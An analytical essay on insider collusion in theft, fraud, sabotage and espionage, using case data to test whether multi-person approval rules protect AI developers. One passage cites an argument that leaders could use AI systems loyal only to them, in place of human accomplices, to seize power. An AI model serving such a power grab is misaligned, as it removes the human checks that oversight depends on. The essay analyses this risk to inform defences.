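# Collusion among insiders in theft, fraud and sabotage, and what it implies for separation of duties at AI developers

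## What collusion is, and why separation of duties depends on its being rare

Insider collusion occurs when two or more people, at least one of whom has authorised access to the victim organisation, cooperate in theft, fraud or sabotage. Many organisations arrange their work so that a wrongdoer would need an accomplice. For example, a bank may require two officials to sign a large cashier's cheque, and a software company may require a second programmer to check code before its release. This is called separation of duties, and it protects an organisation from its own staff only to the extent that accomplices are hard to find. We can estimate how hard they are to find, at least roughly, from several thousand recorded cases of insider crime.

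### Insiders and their partners

An insider is a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, such as an employee or a contractor. The definition includes people who no longer have that access because they can still do harm. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a network engineer at a retailer who created a remote-access token in the name of a fictitious employee. The retailer then fired him. A month later he contacted the IT department under the invented name and persuaded staff to activate the token, and some months after that he used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes.

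Some insiders do harm without meaning to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so a count of incidents based on its definition mixes thieves with people who made a mistake. Only deliberate acts can involve collusion. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), which analysed 67 insider frauds against mostly financial firms in the United States, accordingly included only people who intentionally exceeded or misused their access.

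Collusion means that two or more people knowingly cooperate in an offence and at least one of them is an insider. In insider-insider collusion, at least two of the partners are insiders of the victim organisation. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a department of motor vehicles who, with three accomplices, sold more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licences. One insider took the money in the car park and another processed the applicant inside. In insider-outsider collusion, an insider of the organisation works with someone outside it, such as a buyer, a vendor or a criminal group. A single offence can involve both kinds, and Cummings and colleagues put such cases in a separate category.

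Collusion between insiders matters more to separation of duties than collusion with outsiders. An outsider can pay for stolen data, pose as a customer or set up a false supplier, but normally cannot give an approval. Where a rule requires two insiders, an insider who has found a buyer still needs a second insider. Collusion between insiders was also the less common kind in the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), where about one insider in nine had worked with another insider and one in five with an outsider.

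### Helpers who are not partners

An offence may require the actions or credentials of several people even when only one of them is a criminal. Whether a person counts as colluding depends on what they knew and did.

| Person | Knows of the offence? | Contributes to it? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing partner | Yes | Yes, by choice | Yes |
| Unwitting helper | No | Yes, by an action or through credentials | No |
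| Silent colleague | Yes | No, but does not report it | No |
| Obedient subordinate | Sometimes | Yes, on a superior's order | Only if the subordinate knows |

Three invented cases show where these lines are firm and where they are not.

Suppose a clerk has a dentist's appointment and gives a colleague her password so he can finish her batch of payments. He uses her account to approve a payment to himself. The clerk knowingly broke a rule but didn't know about the theft, so she is an unwitting helper and he acted alone. If she had known why he wanted the password, the two would have colluded, even if she never touched the keyboard. The access log would look the same in either case. An unwitting helper need not even be careless. Cummings and colleagues describe a lead software developer at a credit card company who guessed a co-worker's password and used the account to install a backdoor.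 He used the backdoor to credit himself with about 46 million reward points, and had turned $300,000 worth of them into cash when the company's investigators caught him.

Suppose a manager tells his assistant to sign off an invoice from a company that he secretly owns. If she thinks the invoice is real, she is an unwitting helper. If she knows it is false but signs because she fears for her job, she is colluding, even though the manager only had to find someone who would not refuse, rather than someone who wanted to steal. This case is awkward for any theory of separated duties, and it is plausible. In the frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied, managers drew subordinates into their schemes largely without the subordinates' knowledge.

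A second assistant at the next desk who understands what is going on and keeps quiet is not colluding, since she contributes nothing to the fraud. Her silence still matters, because employees of the victim organisation detected the offences in that study more often than anyone else. Cummings and colleagues warn that staff may be reluctant to report a supervisor, particularly for breaking a rule that seems to have little to do with crime. In more than one case, a manager insisted on delivering account statements to customers by hand, against the rules. He called it good service, but he had altered the statements.

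*A buyer pays an employee.* An engineer copies design files for a competitor who has promised him money. Both know what they are doing, so this is collusion between an insider and an outsider. In a real case, an identity thief offered a bank branch manager $1,000 for each customer account, and the manager passed on the details of 25 people. The thief needed only one insider because the manager could look up the accounts on his own authority. If the thief had instead posed as an auditor and tricked the manager into handing over the details, there would have been no collusion.

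### How the rules work

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person can complete it alone. For example, a firm might pay its suppliers through a program with two steps. Ana enters the payee and the amount, then Ben compares the entry with the invoice and releases the money. The program blocks the account that made the entry from releasing the payment. Ana can enter a payment to herself, but no money moves until Ben releases it.

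The handbook by Gardner and colleagues gives a familiar example of what happens without separation of duties. An executive director had access to both the bank accounts and the accounting system, so he could steal money and hide the theft without involving anyone else. He wrote cheques to himself, changed the payee names in the books to those of regular vendors, and then altered the bank statements to match his false invoices.

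The two-person rule is the simplest form of the same idea. It requires two authorised people to take part in, or approve, one action. Their jobs may differ, as Ana's and Ben's do, or be identical, as with two officials who sign the same cheque. A k-of-n approval rule generalises this by requiring approval from any k of the n people the organisation has authorised. With k = 3 and n = 5, any three of five directors can release a payment, so the firm can still pay its bills when two are away.

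Some arithmetic shows why such rules look so strong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each colleague would join a fraud with probability 0.01, independently of all the others. Ana can turn only to Ben, so her chance of having a willing partner is 1 in 100. If any one of four colleagues could release the payment, the chance that at least one of them is willing would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or nearly 4 in 100. Under a 3-of-5 rule with Ana among the five, she needs at least two of the other four:

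6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,700. Raising k cuts the chance steeply, while enlarging n partly offsets this because Ana has more people to choose from. She must also find out who is willing without approaching someone who will report her, which lowers her chances further.

But the calculation is valid only if each person decides independently. Friends, relatives and people who share a grievance or a boss do not decide independently. If Ana appoints the other four herself, the figure means very little.

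Most organisations also give someone the authority to set a control aside. Both this authority and its use are called an override. For example, if Ben is ill and a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the finance director can release the payment alone. The rule therefore binds everyone except the finance director for as long as the director has this authority.

### From bookkeeping to computers

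Accountants divided duties this way long before computers existed. The person who holds the cash does not also keep the book that records it, so a cashier who pockets money leaves a discrepancy for someone else to find.

Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into the standard literature on computer security in 1975 with *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. If different people or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. Their two examples from outside computing were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires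 only if two people both give the correct command.

The word "single" matters in that sentence because one dishonest keyholder can cause two failures without an accomplice, by committing the breach of trust and by tricking the other keyholder into turning the second key.

In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought together the bookkeeping and computing traditions. Military computer security had focused on secrecy, but commercial firms worry at least as much about falsified records, so Clark and Wilson made separation of duty a central requirement for commercial systems. If different people order the goods, record their arrival and authorise the payment, the records should match what is in the warehouse unless those people conspire. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents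 a three-day meeting in October 1987 that the organisers called in response to the paper.

### The argument in four premises

The rest of the argument depends on the condition "unless those people conspire." The case for a rule that requires k people to approve some harmful act is as follows.

1. The rule makes the act impossible without k people.
2. Groups of k willing insiders seldom form.
3. Organisations tend to catch early the groups that do form.
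4. Nothing can stand in for a willing person.

Therefore the act is unlikely to succeed.

Premise 1 is about the system's design, and an outsider with enough access could test it by inspecting the system. It is false wherever policy alone enforces the rule, because staff can then easily get round separated duties, as Gardner and colleagues note. It is also false wherever one person can rewrite the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder showed that to learn whether someone can get at a file, one must ask whether that person has access now, whether they can change the list of people who have it, whether they can change who may change that list, and so on. The same questions apply to a list of approvers.

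Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and security handbooks tend to assert it without numbers. Gardner and colleagues write that people are generally less likely to commit a malicious act if they must work with someone else to do it, which is plausible, but they give no figure. Case collections can supply figures, but they leave out groups that nobody discovered. The collection behind Gardner and colleagues' handbook holds only cases in which a court convicted the offender or found the offender liable.

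The relevant measure for premise 3 is duration, the time from the start of an offence to its detection. Additional partners could shorten or lengthen it. Each one may boast, quarrel, confess or leave traces, but the partner a wrongdoer most needs is often the person whose job is to notice the offence. Once Ben has joined Ana, the firm has lost its check on the payment and probably also its best chance of hearing about it. The driver's licence ring operated for over five years. This single case doesn't settle whether larger groups are usually detected sooner, but it shows that they aren't always detected early.

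Premise 4 gets the least attention, and the argument fails without it. A payment program records two approvals from two accounts, but it can't detect whether two people wanted the money to go where it went. A wrongdoer can get the second approval by using a borrowed password, deceiving a colleague or instructing an obedient subordinate, and then premise 2 may be true and still make no difference. Premises 1 and 4 together form what may be called the cooperation assumption, which is that separated duties force anyone attempting wrongdoing or a seizure of power to find several willing insiders.

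The assumption also affects how to read the statistics. A low rate of collusion could mean either that the need for partners deters most offenders or that offenders seldom need partners. Only one of the collusion cases studied by Cummings and colleagues involved anyone in a supervisory post, and they took this to indicate that managers could commit their frauds without collusion.

The answer matters particularly to AI developers for two reasons. Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run it. Rules requiring several approvers are also one proposed defence against a power grab, which is an attempt by a person or small group to use the developer's systems to gain power illegitimately. Premise 4 may be weakest in the case of a power grab. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace human staff with AI systems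 loyal to them alone, and so no longer need human supporters.

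## How often insiders acted together

Premise 2 of the argument is that groups of willing insiders seldom form. In American court cases, roughly one malicious insider in eight worked with another insider. Fraud examiners around the world report a partner, inside or outside the organisation, in about half of their cases. These figures conflict less than they seem to, partly because the second includes outside partners. But neither measures how hard it is to find an accomplice, because many offenders never needed one.

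### Insiders in American court cases

CERT, the division of the Software Engineering Institute that studies computer security, keeps a collection of insider incidents. In figures published in 2019, it sorted the malicious insiders in part of that collection by the partners they had worked with:

| Partners | Insiders |
|---|---|
| None | 683 |
| Outsiders only | 171 |
| Other insiders only | 61 |
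| Both insiders and outsiders | 67 |
| Unknown | 123 |

The offences were fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse of systems. Most of the cases came from federal criminal courts, and the institute left out any that were dismissed or settled out of court.

The institute's own figure for collusion with another insider, 11.5% or about one in nine, has everyone in the denominator, including the 123 people whose partners, if they had any, are unknown. (It also implies a total of about 1,117 rather than the 1,105 in the table, a difference too small to matter.) Without the unknowns, the calculation is:

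- 1,105 − 123 = 982 insiders with a known answer
- 61 + 67 = 128 worked with another insider, and 128 / 982 ≈ 13%
- 171 + 61 + 67 = 299 worked with anyone at all, and 299 / 982 ≈ 30%

Leaving out the unknowns means assuming that they colluded as often as everyone else. If all 123 had worked with another insider, the share would be (128 + 123) / 1,105, or about 23%. If none had, it would be about 12%. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, because charging two people leaves a record of both, while there is little reason to record that a defendant had no partner.

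These are also shares of people, and a ring of five may count five times, so the share of cases that involved collusion may be a good deal smaller. If all the collusion was in pairs and the collection contains both members of every pair, the 128 insiders who colluded account for 64 cases. If each of the other 854 insiders, who had no partner inside, was a separate case, there were 918 cases in all, and 7% of them involved two insiders. Larger rings would lower the share further. If the collection instead holds one person from each ring, the share of cases stays at 13%.

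Cummings and colleagues counted cases rather than people. Of the 67 insider frauds they studied, 40 involved no collusion, nine involved collusion with outsiders only, one with other insiders only, and three with both. The researchers could not classify the remaining 14.

Two headline numbers in that study need correcting. It reports collusion in 16% of frauds, which fits 13 of 80, but the 80 include a comparison group of frauds with no malicious insider. The share is 19% of the 67 insider cases, or 25% of the 53 in which it is known whether anyone colluded. The study's summary also mentions only one case of collusion with other insiders, which leaves out three cases with partners both inside and outside the organization. With those included, four of the 53 known cases, or about 8%, had at least two insiders. If all 14 unknown cases did as well, the figure would be 18 of 67, or 27%.

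Four cases are weak evidence. Cummings and colleagues noted that their earlier research had found more collusion between insiders, including a ring that issued fraudulent identification cards at a government agency. They also limited this study to frauds that used information technology, so it largely excludes people who simply took money from a cash drawer.

*Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) examined a larger set of frauds from the CERT collection and found a higher rate of collusion. Among the frauds where it was known whether anyone colluded, 66% involved no collusion, 21% involved outsiders only, 5% involved insiders only and 8% involved both. In total, 13% involved another insider, the same as in the 2019 figures, and 34% involved collusion of any kind. Miller adds that fraud involves collusion more often than the other offences in the collection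 do.

### Fraud examiners' cases

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports much more collusion. Its survey asks each examiner to describe the largest workplace fraud they investigated in roughly the past two years. The investigation must be over, and the examiner must be reasonably sure who did it. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 such cases from 143 countries and territories. One person committed the fraud in 51% of them, two people in 18%, and three or more in 31%.

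These shares include perpetrators who did not work for the victim. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% vendors, 11% customers and 12% others. If each examiner gave one answer, at least two employees took part in 0.49 × 0.48, or about 24%, of all the cases.

An earlier edition, ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), supports this estimate. It compared frauds in which all the perpetrators worked for the victim with frauds in which an insider had an accomplice at a customer or vendor. Each type made up between 21% and 23% of cases. Some of the frauds with an outside accomplice presumably also involved more than one insider, so the share of cases with at least two insiders was probably somewhat higher.

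The share of frauds committed by lone offenders has shown no clear trend. It was slightly more than half in ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2014), less than half in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), and back to about half two years later.

| Edition | One perpetrator | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE, 2014 | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| ACFE, 2016 | 53% | 17% | 30% |
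| ACFE, 2024 | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| ACFE, 2026 | 51% | 18% | 31% |

Some of this movement may reflect only which examiners replied. In the 2026 edition, about 33% of cases in the United States and Canada involved collusion, against 49% overall. Since those two countries supplied 43% of the cases, the rate elsewhere must have been around 61%. If the two countries' share of cases rose by ten percentage points, the overall rate would fall by about three points without any change in how fraudsters behave.

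Group size is more informative than the trend. In the 2016 edition, 47% of frauds had at least two perpetrators. Of those, 63% had at least three, of which 64% had at least four, of which 72% had at least five. The 2014 percentages are almost the same. If each additional partner had been as hard to find as the first, all of these percentages would have been about 47%.

This matters for the calculation behind the 3-of-5 approval rule, because the partners in these frauds did not become involved independently of one another. Recruiting may get easier once a group exists, some workplaces may be corrupt throughout, or some schemes may need many people from the start. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, and the groups include outsiders. But under any of these explanations, requiring a third person may add less protection than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

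### Why the counts disagree

With the unknown cases left out, the counts compare as follows.

| Count | Unit | With any partner | With another insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute | Insiders, several kinds of offence, US | 30% | 13% |
| Cummings and colleagues | Fraud cases, US, mostly finance | 25% | 8% |
| Miller | Frauds in the CERT collection | 34% | 13% |
| ACFE, 2016 | Examiners' largest frauds, worldwide | 44% | At least 21% |
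| ACFE, 2026 | Examiners' largest frauds, worldwide | 49% | About 24% |

Geography seems to explain much of the difference in the share of cases involving any partner. ACFE reports 33% for the United States and Canada, almost the same as the 34% Miller reports for frauds in the CERT collection. If employees make up 48% of the partners in those two countries, as they do worldwide, about 16% of the cases there involved a second employee, which is close to Miller's 13%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two organisations find their cases in such different ways, but it suggests that American prosecutors and fraud examiners see broadly similar crimes.

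Another part of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "collusion", which also covers employees working with outsiders. An outsider took part in at least half of the collusive cases in the 2016 edition, so a finding that half of all frauds involve collusion does not mean that half involve two employees working together. For a rule that requires two insiders, the relevant figures are in the last column of the table and range from 8% to about 24%.

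The measured rate of collusion also depends on the mix of crimes. A bribe takes two people by definition. In the 2014 edition, ACFE found corruption in 57% of frauds by groups but in only 23% of frauds by one person. Those shares imply that about two-thirds of the corruption cases had several perpetrators, compared with less than a third of the other cases. A survey that contains a lot of corruption will therefore show a lot of collusion, and corruption featured in 45% of the 2026 cases. That share varied by industry and was 63% in manufacturing and 54% in technology. The mix has the opposite effect on CERT's figures for all offences together, because they combine fraud with offences such as sabotage.

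The counts all leave out groups that nobody caught, and how cases are selected distorts the rate further. An examiner who reports only their largest case is more likely to report a group, since frauds by groups tend to cost more, and 29% of the examiners in the 2026 survey had investigated over 20 cases in two years. Cases that reach law enforcement also tend to be larger. In the 2024 edition, the median loss was $250,000 in cases that the victim referred to law enforcement and $63,000 in the rest. In 2026, victims referred 54% of cases, and 72% of the referrals led to a conviction, so a collection built on convictions would have included only about four in ten cases. Both kinds of selection probably make collusion look more common than it is among all the frauds that organisations discover. But a group that includes the person responsible for checking may never be discovered, which would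 make collusion look less common than it is, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### Whether rare means difficult

Even if 13% is the right figure, it does not show that willing partners are hard to find. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees who would like to steal, and investigators catch everyone who steals.

At the lax company, 870 of the 1,000 thieves can steal alone. The other 130 need a second insider to get past a control, and all of them find one, so 13% of the thefts involve collusion.

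At the strict company, only 100 can steal alone. The other 900 need a second insider, but 15 find one and 885 give up. Of the 115 thefts, 15 involve collusion, which is again 13%.

The two companies would report the same rate of collusion, even though the control stops nobody at the lax company and 98% of the people who face it at the strict one. They differ in how many people wanted to commit an offence that they could not commit alone. That number is the denominator needed to calculate the share of people the control stops, and collecting more cases of completed offences would not provide it.

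In real organisations, as in the lax company, many offenders could act alone. ACFE attributes more than half of the frauds in its 2026 edition to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. Cummings and colleagues describe a loan processor at a bank who had full rights to read and change loan records. She took out two legitimate loans totalling $39,000, raised the amounts herself, and withdrew the difference. By the time an audit found documents missing from her file, she had stolen about $112,000. She had no partner and apparently didn't need one.

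In the same study, 31 of the 61 insiders whose jobs were on record were managers or held similar senior posts. There was one collusion case among those 31 (about 3%), compared with 12 among the remaining 36 insiders in the study (one in three). The numbers are small and most of the partners were outsiders, but the gap fits the researchers' view that managers did not need partners.

Other comparisons also suggest that insiders collude more often when a partner makes the crime easier. A bank clerk who steals customers' personal details, for example, usually needs someone to buy them or to impersonate the customers. In Miller's data, 148 of the 274 frauds aimed at personal information (54%) involved collusion, compared with 22% of the other 526 frauds, which mostly targeted money, accounting records and payment systems. In the one case where Cummings and colleagues found collusion only between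 insiders, the two had separate access to intellectual property, and working together made the theft easier.

However, this is weaker evidence about how hard it is to find a partner than it appears. If an offence needs two people, as bribery does, every completed case will involve two people, no matter how many would-be offenders looked for a partner and gave up. The comparisons show that the overall rate of collusion depends heavily on how often offenders need help, but not that partners are easy to find. A low overall rate therefore gives little support to premise 2. The kinds of partner also differ. Someone who buys stolen identities is already involved in crime, whereas a colleague who approves payments has probably never considered stealing anything.

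The counts also leave out some of the deterrence that controls achieve. An insider who cannot find a partner may switch to an offence that doesn't need one. Ana, who can't release a payment to herself without Ben, might pad her travel expenses instead. ACFE found in 2014 that expense fraud, payroll fraud and theft of cash were all more common among lone offenders than among groups. If some of those lone offenders would have preferred a bigger fraud with a partner, separation of duties prevented that fraud, but the statistics include them only as insiders who acted alone.

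The opposite error is also possible, because an offender may need help from people who don't know they are assisting a crime. Miller describes a manager who stole almost $50 million over nearly 20 years by issuing fraudulent refunds to fake companies, with the help of at least nine unwitting accomplices. The manager persuaded the employer to keep an old computer system rather than move to one with better controls, told co-workers that the money came from an inheritance, and gave them some of it for tuition and funerals. The case involved no collusion, even though at least ten people took part. In another of Miller's cases, a currency trader whose trades were losing money convinced co-workers not to track and validate them. If many lone offenders got past a second person in this way, the low rate of collusion is better evidence that colleagues are easy to fool than that they are reluctant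 to steal.

Cummings and colleagues describe a 2004 study of 23 insider incidents in banking and finance. In 85% of them, someone else knew about the insider's actions before or during the offence, which still went ahead. This is another reason not to treat a low rate of collusion as proof that approaching colleagues is dangerous, although the person who knew need not have been a colleague, and knowing about a theft is different from agreeing to help with it.

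### What would supply the missing denominator

Ideally, researchers would know how many insiders faced a control that required a second insider, how many looked for one, and how many succeeded. No one can observe a private wish to steal, but several more practical measurements would narrow the range between the lax company and the strict one.

The cheapest study would sort existing cases by the control that the offender faced. Investigators would record whether a working rule required another insider's approval for each offence, and how the offender obtained it, whether from a willing partner, by deceiving someone, with borrowed credentials or through an override. None of the counts above divide cases this way, although ACFE already asks its examiners how many people took part and which weakness in the controls contributed to the fraud. The breakdown would show how often offenders who got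 past a two-person rule did so by colluding, but not how often the rule held, because the cases would still leave out people who gave up.

Records of failed approaches would help to fill that gap. Employees sometimes report that a colleague asked them to join a scheme, and an organisation could log these reports separately from completed frauds. In the 2026 edition, tips exposed 43% of the frauds and more than half of the tips came from employees, so channels for such reports exist. The count would be too low, because some people who refuse don't report it, but it would still set an upper limit on the success rate. For example, if a firm logged 40 refusals for every ten rings it discovered, at most one in five of the approaches it knew about had worked.

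A randomised trial would come closest to measuring how often would-be offenders find a partner when they can't act alone. Suppose a bank requires a second approval for transfers at half of its branches, chosen at random, for a year. If the branches without the rule have 100 frauds by lone employees, and the branches with it have five frauds by pairs and none by individuals, then about one in twenty would-be offenders found a partner. The bank would also have to count expense fraud and other substitutes, and allow for the possibility that pairs are harder to catch. Fraud is rare enough that only a very large organisation, or several together, could get a clear answer.

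Experiments could directly study how one insider recruits another. Cummings and colleagues describe a double-blind simulation that tested whether malicious and benign insiders behave differently enough for security staff to tell them apart. Employees of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, volunteered to play one role or the other, and both groups sought similar information. A similar experiment could offer participants a reward that they can collect only if a second person breaks a rule, and then record how many ask, whom they choose and who agrees. Participants would probably agree more often than people asked to join a real theft, because they would not risk prison.

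## Collusion in sabotage and in theft of secrets or nuclear material

Most of the insider collusion that has been counted is fraud for money, but someone who misuses a powerful technology probably has more in common with saboteurs, spies and thieves of nuclear material. These offenders differ considerably in how often they have partners. Computer saboteurs seem nearly always to act alone. Spies and thieves of trade secrets usually have a partner outside the organisation, and less often one inside it. Teams of insiders are most common in thefts of cash, weapons and other guarded goods. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, covers 62 crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear site, 20 of which involved at least two insiders. Many of the thieves who had partners could have managed without them.

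### Sabotage

*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (US Secret Service and CERT, 2005) examined 49 attacks on American organisations between 1996 and 2002, excluding crimes committed mainly for money or to steal something. It gives no count of partners, but it describes 49 insiders for 49 incidents, so either no attack involved a second insider or the study profiled only the main offender in each case. Even if no attack involved a second insider, such collusion may be uncommon rather than absent, because a true rate of 6% would still produce no pairs in 49 cases about one time in twenty (0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05).

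Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the attacks, and a specific event, most often a firing, set off 92% of them. In one case, a company's president told a graphic artist that the company planned to suspend him. Later that day the artist got into the network from outside, deleted information and altered the company's website. Most of the saboteurs planned further ahead and so had time to look for a partner, but they apparently had little need for one. Eighty-six percent of the insiders held or had held technical jobs, and 38% were system administrators.

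Fewer than half of the attackers still had authorised access at the time of the attack. Most compromised an account, created a backdoor account or used an account that several people shared. A former administrator who logs in through a shared account depends on his old colleagues' carelessness but doesn't need their agreement. The figures don't show how well such a person would do if deleting a database required two people.

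At least one pair of insiders has committed physical sabotage together. Three of the 62 crimes in Hoffman and colleagues' study were acts of vandalism, two of them by lone employees. One man planted a virus that wiped out 68,000 payroll records two days after his company fired him, and another set fire to a wooden shack about 100 feet from a nuclear reactor. In the third case, two employees of a commercial nuclear power plant damaged fuel to draw attention to what they considered poor security and unsafe storage, and planned a press conference afterwards. Both had served on nuclear-powered ships in the US Navy and had passed thorough background checks. They also both had routine access to the fuel, so neither needed the other's help to reach it.

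An outside partner can matter more than an inside one. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who had no known partner inside South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, detonated explosives on the head of a reactor's pressure vessel there before the plant began operating. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, call this the most spectacular known case of nuclear sabotage by an insider. According to Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Wilkinson stole the plant's blueprints while working there as a contractor and took them to the African National Congress, which trained him and encouraged him to carry out the attack himself. He regained access to the plant by getting a second temporary job there, smuggled the mines in using wine decanters, and took them into the reactor room through the ventilation system.

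### Trade secrets

CERT's researchers distinguish two kinds of insiders who steal intellectual property. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or their own business. An "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders to steal for some larger purpose. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) applies these profiles to 29 thefts that benefited a foreign company or government. It attributes 19 to ambitious leaders and 10 to entitled independents.

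This probably overstates how many of the thefts involved several insiders. Taken literally, it would mean that two-thirds did, a far higher rate than in any of the fraud counts. The foreign organisation influenced or at least knew about the theft in 18 cases, and Collins and colleagues put all 18 under "ambitious leader", including some where no recruit is apparent. For example, a senior research engineer at a manufacturer sold its trade secrets to a foreign organisation for more than five years, for over $150,000. He sent the material by email and fax and had the payments sent to relatives. The account mentions no colleague helping him. Collins and colleagues say only that some of the 29 cases involved more than one insider. It is more certain that 18 of the 29 thieves (62%) had a partner outside the organisation, but even that share reflects the choice to study only thefts with a foreign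 beneficiary.

Many of the thieves could have used a partner inside. The researchers knew what computer access the thief had in 21 cases:

- In 11, the thief had permission to see the stolen material.
- In six, the thief had an account but no permission to see it.
- In four, the thief had no authorised computer access at all.

In 10 of these 21 cases, the thief had to get past some limit on access. The four thieves with no access bribed other employees, stole their credentials or tricked people into helping. Only bribery requires a second willing insider, and Collins and colleagues do not say how many of the four used it.

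### Espionage

A successful spy usually has a partner outside, the foreign government that receives the information, but less often has one inside. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed 209 people for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. The department founded the centre after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for some 20 years and led a ring. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Family or friends recruited 40% of those recruits, and foreign intelligence services recruited the rest.

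These percentages imply that family or friends recruited about 16% of the 67 (0.4 × 0.4), or 11 people, which is roughly how many spies had a partner besides the foreign government. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out anyone who volunteered first and then brought in others. But the estimate overstates collusion between insiders if many of the relatives and friends worked somewhere else. The 67 also include people who leaked information or broke export laws, whose partners may have differed from those of traditional spies.

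Camp and Williams studied ten spies between 1941 and 2001, chosen for the lessons they offer to people who guard nuclear sites. One, the US Army sergeant Clyde Conrad, deliberately recruited vulnerable junior soldiers into a ring. The members had different kinds of access and knowledge, which helped the group, but the description doesn't show that obtaining any single document required two of them.

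Most of the others did not need a spy ring, since seven of the ten obtained what they passed on in their normal work. Those who wanted more mainly asked colleagues for it as a favour, which often made the colleagues suspicious but did not require them to become spies. Glenn Souther, a Navy reservist who spied for the Soviet Union, instead came to work at odd hours. His facility kept no record of who came and went, and Camp and Williams suggest that a two-person rule would have helped.

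### Crimes that resemble a nuclear theft

Hoffman and colleagues had few nuclear crimes to study, so they looked for other crimes that had something in common with a nuclear attack. Most of their 62 cases were thefts or robberies, many from banks, armoured-car companies, museums and military stores.

| Who took part | Crimes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One insider alone | 18 | 29% |
| One insider with outsiders | 24 | 39% |
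| Several insiders with outsiders | 8 | 13% |
| Several insiders only | 12 | 19% |

Several insiders took part in 32% of the crimes, compared with between 8% and about 24% in the counts of fraud and mixed insider crime. Selection probably explains much of the gap. The researchers excluded petty thefts and drew partly on earlier material about crimes complex enough to require a team. They began with 97 incidents, then dropped 22, mostly because too little was known, and another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. They call their results descriptive, and 32% should not be read as the rate for insider crime in general.

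Bunn and Sagan cite the same study as showing that insider conspiracies made up "approximately 10 percent" of the crimes, but RAND counted 19% for groups made up entirely of insiders and 32% with mixed groups included. The error weakens their argument that nuclear managers underrate such groups. In a survey they describe, most nuclear security experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together.

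The insider-only groups were also larger than a two-person rule allows for. Four of the 12 were pairs, and one was of unknown size. The other seven had four, five, seven, eight, 11, 22 and at least 50 members, so the median known size was five. The mixed groups had fewer insiders. The 32 crimes that involved outsiders had 49 insiders in total. Twenty-four of those crimes had one insider each, and the other eight had an average of about three.

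Hoffman and colleagues concluded that only two of the 12 crimes by insider-only groups, both at post offices, required a specific person's involvement. Each insider already had routine access to the target, and in most cases the partners mainly gave one another the courage to go ahead.

This may understate what the partners contributed, because a thief must avoid notice as well as reach the goods. The following cases show how access and oversight were divided.

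| Crime | Who held which access | What the partners added |
|---|---|---|
| Eight post office employees took $104,500 | Clerks handled the cash, and their supervisor signed the daily tallies | The supervisor's signature, which the scheme needed |
| At least 50 US Marines stole military equipment | Some could check equipment out, and others kept the inventory | Concealment, although the inventory was already slipshod |
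| Seven guards stole over $3 million from parking meters | The guards collected the coins, and supervisors on the spot took part | The removal of supervision |
| A father and son robbed an armoured car | The son worked inside it, and the father was a supervisor | Entry to the car, and help in overpowering the other guard |
| Eleven of 16 people in a Federal Reserve coin department stole over $60,000 | All worked in the department | Probably little, since it had no supervisors or other security |

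In another case, soldiers and National Guardsmen stole land mines and other weapons and sold them to the White Patriot Party, a white supremacist organisation. The people in charge of the inventory took part in that theft too. On this broader test, partners helped defeat a control in at least five of the 12 crimes, and some of those partners were the people responsible for catching the thief.

Outsiders, by contrast, helped to carry out the crime or made it profitable. In nine of the 32 cases, the insider only supplied information, caused a delay or created a diversion. At a US naval aviation depot, one employee had complete control over the movement of aircraft parts, so he needed no second insider, only a buyer. He stole a part every two weeks for several years on behalf of a criminal organisation, which sold the parts to Iran.

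None of the organisations in the study had security equal to that of a nuclear facility, so the cases are weak evidence of how often insiders would find partners if a strong control kept them from acting alone.

### Known nuclear cases

Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan. They think insiders were also responsible for the other known thefts, because nobody noticed that the material was missing. A few of the recorded cases involved collusion among insiders.

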